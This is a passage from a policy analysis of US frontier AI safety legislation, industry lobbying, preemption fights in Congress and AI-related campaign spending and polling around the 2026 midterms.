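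### What survived from SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in computing, large fine-tuners, cloud providers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500m revenue | Large developers, using California's thresholds | Same thresholds as California |
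| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
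| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Liability for harm | State could seek uncapped damages | No new liability | No new liability | No new liability, existing rights unchanged |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

Legislators kept the parts of SB 1047 that require developers to document and disclose information, but dropped those that would have let the state stop a release or recover the cost of a disaster. They also dropped the duties on cloud providers and fine-tuners. Of the dropped provisions, only the audit requirement later returned, in a different state.

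SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model with a computing cost of $1 billion. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The newer laws go further than SB 1047 in a few ways. Among the state bills that CSIS compared, SB 53 was the first to include the risk of developers losing control of a model. Illinois requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Covering internal use matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before the public can.

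### Why did these bills succeed?

SB 53's lighter burden best explains why it became law after the 2024 bill was vetoed. Most frontier developers already published safety policies and descriptions of their models, though inconsistently, and all except Meta had signed the EU code. As with SB 1119, they therefore had less reason to fight the bill. Hochul's decision also fits this explanation, since she signed only after legislators agreed to remove the heaviest duties.

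The burden on developers explains the outcome in Illinois less well. SB 315 requires more of developers than SB 53 does, yet it passed with far less opposition. Both bills are light compared with SB 1047, but if burden alone mattered, the audit requirement should have lost SB 315 some votes.

The expert report helped Newsom in particular. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 wrote parts of it into law. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested, especially from a group that included a prominent opponent of SB 1047. But legislators removed the audits even though the report favoured third-party evaluations, so expert support made the bill easier to sign but did not determine its contents. Hochul and Pritzker signed their laws without commissioning a comparable report.

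The developers' positions changed more than the governors' did.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Thought benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | Critical at first, later supportive | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for federal or EU commitments to count as compliance | Pressed for a match with California | Endorsed |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Meta gave qualified praise after passage | Trade groups representing them opposed it | A trade group representing them opposed it |

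OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism". If Congress will not set a national rule, large states can pass matching laws that amount to one. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, from May 2026, Lehane said he had modelled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists got many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy advocates disliked those laws, partly because the laws stopped people from suing.

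A preference for matching laws explains the rewriting of the RAISE Act well, but from that preference alone we would expect OpenAI to have fought the Illinois audit. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, told Politico he had expected the company to fight it and was pleasantly surprised. Calvin is no friend of OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, so his favorable reaction is more credible.

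Fear of a worse law partly explains why a developer would endorse SB 315. Lehane told Politico that Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway and the only question was what kind of rules they would choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SB 315 costs a developer $5 million and that without it there is a 10% chance of a liability law costing $100 million. If endorsing SB 315 cuts that chance to 2%, the developer avoids an expected cost of $8 million and comes out $3 million ahead. Such a law was at least under consideration, since Anthropic's preferred bill included liability for harm to children. OpenAI had also just been criticized for supporting a liability shield that had little chance of passing.

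Public concern about AI probably contributed as well. Lehane said OpenAI wanted fairly strong safety rules partly because they could halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI. A lobbyist has good reason to describe the company's motives generously, but this motive is also commercial, since a company can lose customers and data center permits if the public turns against its industry. The votes are also consistent with public concern playing a role. In Arnold's account, legislators worry about what inattentive voters might come to think, and no member of the Illinois House wanted to be on record against AI safety.

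If so, general unease about AI helped a bill that hardly anyone had heard of. The chatbot cases were different because parents and journalists were following the subject of the bill itself. People in Illinois were probably more worried about jobs and children than about biological weapons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and critic of SB 1047, made a similar point about SB 53. He doubted that disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies.

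Elite concern also rose that spring. In April Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, briefly considered requiring developers to submit models for government review before release. In May 2026, Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified in Springfield that three leading developers had reported their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators who heard this had a stronger reason to want audits than those who had dropped them the previous summer.

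No single explanation covers all three laws. A bill almost had to keep the burden low to get a governor's signature. OpenAI's change of position and the events of spring 2026 best explain why Illinois could go a little further, but they came so close together that we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Do modest laws lead to tighter ones?

Anthropic seems to think each state can pass a slightly stronger law than the last, a strategy Terms.Law describes as a ratchet. By July 2026 the company was supporting a Massachusetts proposal to make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. That would go further than Illinois's law, under which an auditor checks only whether a company has followed the rules and its own plan.

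A law requiring safety plans plausibly makes a law requiring audits easier to write, because an auditor can't check whether a company has followed its plan unless it has one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the two earlier laws. Edly-Allen could therefore argue about one new duty instead of a whole new system.

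CSIS sees the opposite pattern in the same laws, a "lock-in effect". After California settled on disclosure, New York's law and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, quickly moved towards the same model. The RAISE Act became weaker after SB 53 passed, which is hard to reconcile with a ratchet towards stricter laws. Jon Iwry, a fellow at a University of Pennsylvania research centre, told Capitol News Illinois that it was still an open question whether these laws would be a springboard or become the long-term norm.

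OpenAI clearly wants the tightening to stop. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists independent audits among the core elements of a state law, which is a change from 2025. But he warns against "policy creep" and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Companies used to resist audits but now include them in the standard they want other states to copy, and they object to any further requirements on the same grounds they once used against audits.

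Illinois's later law was stronger, but New York's bill became weaker. So much had changed by 2026 that Illinois might have passed an audit law even without California's example. A state tightening its own frontier law would be better evidence. California may have begun to do this with SB 813, depending on what the law turns out to require of frontier developers.

SB 315 also limits how far it can ratchet up regulation. It bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models and lets developers comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require similar audits and equally strict incident reports. This compliance option is narrower than the one OpenAI asked Newsom for in 2025, because signing the EU code would not be enough.

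### Are the laws too weak to matter?

Critics argue that these laws mostly require companies to keep doing what they already do. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum that everyone could agree on, and cites evidence that existing practice is poor. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-rated company 34%. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

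The developer also chooses what its plan promises. The NYU centre quotes one company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that the company had broken that statement. A company that writes a vague plan and follows it can pass its audit. In Illinois, a company can also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

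The three states also cannot stop a release by showing that a model is too dangerous. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public voluntarily, and a competitor with a similar model could have released it after publishing the required documents.

The laws may also miss some leading developers. CSIS used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By those estimates, the laws would cover xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic, the developer that has supported the laws most consistently. Transformer assumed that SB 53 also covers Anthropic, Google and Meta. Outside estimates of training compute are uncertain, and the Illinois definition counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so the laws could cover more companies than the estimates suggest.

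Supporters reply that a legal duty differs from a voluntary promise even when the words are the same. A developer that abandons a voluntary policy risks bad publicity, while one that breaks its published plan in Illinois faces a fine and an auditor's report. The laws also punish false statements about catastrophic risk. Transformer adds that published plans could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. SB 53 may therefore make existing liability easier to prove, though it created no new liability. For example, if most developers test for a danger and one does not, a victim's lawyer can point to the difference.

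AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI had welcomed the veto of SB 1047. The NYU centre accepts that the Illinois audit is modest, but expects it to create demand for auditors and methods that barely exist. It wants other states to go further by setting standards for what an adequate safety plan must contain.

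The reply is persuasive about dishonest or careless companies, because disclosure, whistleblowers and audits all make them more likely to get caught. It is much less persuasive about a company that openly accepts a high risk, since the laws mainly ensure that regulators and the public can find out what the company has decided. The first real test of an audit will come in Illinois, where large developers must hire auditors starting in 2028.

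## Do voters' concerns outweigh industry money in Congress and at elections?

Congress can override state laws on AI, and since 2025 the industry has repeatedly asked it to. Companies, executives and investors have also put tens of millions of dollars into congressional elections. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so these fights set public opinion against industry money on a larger scale than any of the state cases.

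### Many people agree, but few make AI a priority

In late September 2026, 86% of American adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Gallup survey in spring 2025 had already found that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed progress.

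Far fewer people prioritize AI than the economy or the cost of living. In an October AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In a September survey by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, 16% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, compared with 60% for the cost of living (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026).

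| Answer | Pollster, 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is important to establish guardrails for AI | Quinnipiac, September | 91% |
| Companies should meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac, September | 86% |
| Prefers candidates who support stricter guardrails | Quinnipiac, September | 71% |
| AI is among the most important issues for my vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% |
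| AI is a priority for the president and Congress | Navigator, September | 16% |
| Computers or technology is the country's most important problem | Gallup, January to July | 1% or less |

The 71% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a survey of registered voters. A voter can prefer stricter guardrails and still choose the candidate with the better plan for grocery prices, so the figure does not necessarily threaten candidates who side with the industry.

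Salience is rising from this low base. Navigator's 16% was more than double the 7% it had found in December 2025. Over the same nine months, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of AI rose from 41% to 51%. AI gained ground despite competition from other issues. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation, the leading issue for four years, became more important than ever in October. In Wlezien's terms, the weight voters give AI may have grown by more than these polls suggest, because the results also depend on how serious other problems are.

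When Punchbowl News surveyed congressional staff in April, few in either party expected AI to matter to voters. We don't know whether they changed their minds after the summer.

Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI either. Half of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on the issue. Two months later, Quinnipiac found that 42% of voters trusted Democrats more to handle it and 29% trusted Republicans more. Much of the difference between the polls probably comes from their questions, since Quinnipiac didn't offer "no difference between the parties" as an answer and respondents had to volunteer it. Democrats also led on all six of the other issues in the Quinnipiac poll, including immigration, so their lead on AI may mostly reflect how unpopular Republicans were that autumn.

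### Data centers, jobs, children and catastrophe

People who worry about AI worry about different things, and a law that addresses one concern may do nothing for another.

Opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, has grown fastest. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans who opposed building one in their community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed in the Navigator survey. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten were against a local AI data center in May, 48% of them strongly. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the year.

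Most of this opposition has little to do with how safe the models are. Navigator's respondents worried mainly about electricity bills (44%) and water (38%), and a company can address both without changing its AI. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide bans on new data centers weakens if companies promise to pay related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage.

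Fear of losing work to technology is also rising. Gallup found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Most workers still don't fear this for their own jobs, though they may for other people's.

Politicians' behaviour is good evidence that voters' concerns about children carry weight. When President Trump ordered his staff in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI rules, he told them to leave state child safety laws alone and made a similar exception for state rules on data centers. These two AI subjects have angered the most parents and neighbours, and the president evidently did not want a fight over either.

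Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover some of both, but few respondents are likely to have heard of them.

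Leicht was largely right that voters would worry about jobs, children and big companies, although data centers have become a bigger issue than any of these. A member of Congress who wants to please voters worried about AI could therefore spend a whole term on electricity prices and chatbots without addressing frontier models.

### The attempts to override state laws

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws nearly succeeded because hardly anyone noticed it. In May 2025 House Republicans used the omnibus technique that Arnold described, putting a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Republican Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known about the provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

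The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, under a procedure reserved for taxes and spending. To make the moratorium eligible, senators tied it to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

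That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was bound to fail, so its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. Because an executive order cannot override a state law by itself, he told the Justice Department to set up a group to sue states and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. The order needed no votes in Congress, and it has had some effect, including the Justice Department's support for xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

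In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for overriding state laws that place undue burdens on AI. It would leave states free to enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, and it opposed creating a new AI regulator.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more balanced draft on 4 June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Under that wording, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois look most likely to be blocked, while laws on how employers use AI look safer. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state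 laws for 3 years* reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, although it would have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers. Unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

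By September, senators were negotiating their own draft bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What companies would have to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
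| Budget bill, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Nothing new | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Defence bill, 2025 | Much of their power over AI | Little or nothing, in the versions leaders discussed | Leaders dropped it |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that place undue burdens on AI | Some protections for children | No law |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits | No law |
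| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws | Meet a duty of care, accept that the government can block a release | No law |

Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026, and any bill still not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January. But supporters of preemption clearly now have to offer more in return for it. In 2025 they offered nothing, while by September 2026 the senators negotiating it wanted a power to block releases, which legislators in all three states with frontier AI laws had left out.

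Public concern and the alarm that spring over Anthropic's Mythos model may have helped to increase the concessions Republicans had to offer Democrats. Senate rules are another likely reason. Most bills outside the budget procedure need 60 votes, so Republicans need some Democratic support.

### Why it is easier to stop a bill than to pass one

The people who defeated the moratorium disagreed about AI policy, but they had to agree only that the moratorium was worse than leaving things alone. Many Democrats, unions and consumer groups wanted states to regulate companies because Congress would not. Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. Child safety groups wanted to keep particular laws, and musicians wanted to protect their voices.

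Such a coalition can block almost any bill but can rarely pass one. Suppose, for example, that 40 senators want strict federal rules, 25 want to leave AI to the states, and 35 want a light national standard that overrides state law.

| Proposal | Strict-rules group (40) | States group (25) | Light-standard group (35) | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override state laws, few federal rules | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
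| Strict federal rules, state laws stay | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Moderate federal rules, override state laws | 20 | 0 | 35 | 55 |

Seventy-five of the 100 senators want Congress to act, yet no proposal gets 60 votes. The compromise comes closest, but half of the senators who want strict rules oppose it because they think it gives up too much. The Obernolte–Trahan draft faced a similar problem because it was too strict for some supporters of preemption and too weak for many supporters of regulation.

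If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force, so companies that want federal law to override them lose, while companies that fear a strict federal law win. Many companies both want the override and fear a strict law, so deadlock does not show that either voters or industry have prevailed.

It also isn't clear that voters had much to do with stopping the moratorium. Governors, attorneys general and advocacy groups did most of the visible work, which makes this mainly a case of elite attention. But many of these opponents were elected officials who answer to voters at home, and some had signed or defended the state laws in question. Attention did defeat the measure, as the simple claim about noisy bills predicts, though much of the industry wanted it to pass. Culpepper's account fits better, since business did well while the provision was obscure and lost after it became widely known.

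### Two campaign networks

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI industry's campaign money in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state law. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network started with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

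Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

One part of the industry was paying to elect people who would regulate it, so the contest was not simply between industry and the public. In the most expensive race, the side favoring regulation spent more.

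Leading the Future copies the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward those who did not. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of these groups' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. Like Nader after his early successes, a super PAC with that reputation can influence legislators without having to fight every time.

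Invented numbers can illustrate this fear. Suppose a legislator expects to gain one percentage point of the vote by supporting an AI bill, but sees a 30% chance that a super PAC will respond with a campaign that would lose them five points. The expected loss is 1.5 points, which is more than the gain, so it is safer to stay out. If other candidates then survive such campaigns and the legislator lowers the estimated damage to two points, the expected loss falls to 0.6 points and supporting the bill becomes worthwhile. Election results can therefore influence legislators who were never targeted.

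### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, and the winner was almost certain to be elected.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, or roughly $23 million together. Sledge, using Federal Election Commission records, puts the total at $21.3 million, about 42% of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries. The two reporters may have counted different groups or dates, but either total is extraordinary for one House primary.

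Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so money alone cannot explain the result. Lasher had also worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, which must have helped him in the district. Still, Bores was Leading the Future's first target, and a legislator elsewhere might well take his defeat as a warning.

Voters did not reject AI regulation either, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Some of the early advertisements against Bores attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration authorities, and did not mention his AI bill. An industry group that thought AI regulation was unpopular would have had little reason to avoid the subject. The race is good evidence that the industry cared about the RAISE Act, but weak evidence about whether voters did.

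### November, and how to read a win rate

After the primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

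Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". By the end of the cycle, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

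Both industries have nevertheless described their results favourably, and White explains how they can. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were expected to be.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Races | Wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
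| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Both | 92 | 84 | 91% |

A group's overall win rate depends mostly on how many safe seats it chooses. If Fairshake had backed another 100 certain winners at a few thousand dollars each, its rate would have risen to 96% without changing who went to Congress. Contributions in safe seats may still buy goodwill from people who will write the laws, but they don't show whether a group can defeat an opponent.

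The figures on industry losses also need care, because most of the money came from crypto. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. Candidates backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto spent $64 million in a single Ohio Senate race, so these totals show little about how AI money performed.

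Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most of the Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost their close races. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. Public First was therefore too generous to its own side when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

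A national swing against Republicans explains both sets of losses more simply. Five weeks before the election, Quinnipiac found that 51% of voters wanted Democrats to win the House and 39% wanted Republicans to, while 61% disapproved of Trump's performance. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

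Data centers were a partial exception. EconoTimes reports that Gallup found 30% of registered voters considered data center construction extremely important to their vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats in key races. That anger is hard to separate from unhappiness about prices, since many people dislike data centers because of their electricity bills.

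Ballot measures give clearer evidence because voters were deciding only on data centers. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures held on the same day. The places that voted were not a random sample, since opponents had to organize to get a measure on the ballot. Even so, the result resembles the Swiss vote on executive pay.

### Did any of this change the law?

Some politicians think a fight with the AI industry helps them. When Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would spend millions against Bores, Bores told reporters he was passing the message on to his constituents. Andrews made a nickname out of her opponent's data center connection. Candidates seem to have learned that voters dislike the industry. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests the candidates are right.

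A politician can benefit from that dislike without passing a law. Members of Congress get credit for a speech or a vote whether or not the bill succeeds, which the political scientist David Mayhew called position taking. Attacking an AI company is also much quicker than writing a federal standard, which takes months of bargaining and is likely to disappoint some of the people who wanted it.

September 2026 was the best test so far of whether concern about AI safety could influence Congress. Warnings about rogue AI agents had set off a national argument over whether to slow development. Quinnipiac found that 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here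 are five bills to watch*).

None of this produced a federal law on frontier models. But the surge came only weeks before an election, when members of Congress spend much of their time campaigning, so the lack of a law by December is not strong evidence that concern has no effect. The Clean Air Act of 1970 took most of a year, even with both parties competing to look tougher on pollution.

It is also unclear how much opinion changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The warnings may have made people who were already worried think about AI more often, without persuading many others. That would still be a rise in salience, but it could fade quickly, as concern about guns did in the months after Uvalde.

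The campaign money has not clearly changed the law either. Since Leading the Future launched, three states have enacted frontier safety laws, and the Illinois House passed the strictest of them unanimously while the group still had plenty to spend. Congress has refused to override state laws, but it has not passed a safety law of its own, and many members may have avoided the subject because they saw what happened to Bores. We can't observe the bills legislators decided not to write, so the fear White describes could be important and still leave little evidence.

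Investors appear to have expected some change. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which Smith connects to the new political situation, though share prices fall for many reasons. Smith thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher industry oversight. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

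## Should supporters of frontier AI regulation seek public attention or avoid it?

Supporters of frontier AI regulation disagree about how to use the opportunity the new Congress gives them. Some want to involve as many voters as possible, because they expect companies to win any fight the public doesn't follow. Others would rather bargain with companies and legislators in private, because they expect a popular campaign to produce a bad law or none at all.

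### The case for avoiding attention

Leicht makes the fullest case for keeping frontier safety quiet. His argument has four premises:

1. Voters will notice that AI matters before they can tell which of its effects are dangerous.
2. Politicians will respond by attaching AI to causes they already champion.
3. Frontier safety rules need precision, because a rule that is slightly wrong can make things worse.
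4. Experts on both sides can keep the subject quiet for long enough to reach a deal.

Leicht recommends avoiding public attention only in some cases. He thinks a policy like large-scale redistribution to displaced workers could never pass without strong public support. He also thinks attention works well for stopping a proposal, as it did with the 2025 moratorium.

ChinaTalk's interview *How AI becomes a political crisis* gives an example of why AI legislation needs to be precise. Strict rules on releasing models could encourage companies to keep their best models for internal use, where someone could still steal them or the developer could lose control of them. That is a good reason to be careful with strong measures such as licensing. Precision matters much less for laws like SB 53, since a badly written requirement to publish a safety plan is more likely to be useless than dangerous.

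Probably no one can keep AI as a whole quiet anymore. Leicht suggests that groups on both sides use campaign money to steer politicians towards other subjects. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Frontier safety may be easier to keep quiet, since most of that concern is about other things. Leicht told ChinaTalk that safety probably won't become a mass issue, and that good policy may need only the attention of senior officials.

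There is some evidence that worried officials can act faster than Congress. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became heavily involved in AI policy because banks were alarmed about cyberattacks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. However, the deadline also followed a period of public alarm, and a president can easily drop such a demand.

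### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Leicht's main example of what attention does to policy is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and let communities reject data centers. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment.

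Leicht calls this an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea, and says even people inclined to support it defend it mainly for the message it sends. In his view, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against AI even without safety advocates, because opposing it fits their broader case against corporate power. Safety advocates did reach Sanders early. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, in February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. Leicht thinks such contacts changed the politicians' rhetoric without improving the policy.

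His criticism is mostly fair. The approval requirement covers all AI products, including harmless ones, and safety is one item in a list that also includes apprenticeships. A company could keep training models in the data centers it already has.

But Leicht does not discuss how the bill would change companies' incentives. Deadlock in Congress now suits any company that fears a strict federal law, but under a moratorium it would hurt the companies, so they would have to press Congress to act. The bill also addresses the objection that companies would build abroad, since it bans exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

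When the sponsors announced the bill in March, an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. It gained support after the midterms. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that on 17 November a group including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called for its passage. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also wanted a moratorium. The economist Matt Hasan pointed out in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) that support for holding data center companies to account is still much wider than support for a national halt.

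So far, the Sanders bill supports Leicht's prediction that attention leads to imprecise proposals, but three other bills count against it. Hashim and colleagues describe them as serious frontier AI bills, all under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
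| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release, which addresses the problem Leicht raised. The draft was this precise even though it came a few weeks after an election in which AI got more attention than ever before. None of the three bills has passed, though, and only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Companies have barely started lobbying for amendments, so we don't know how much of this precision would survive.

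### Secret Congress

In 2021, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias made a more general argument for avoiding attention in the newsletter Slow Boring. They noticed that a supposedly gridlocked Congress kept passing substantial laws by large bipartisan majorities, and proposed that these laws passed because few people were watching. They called this "Secret Congress".

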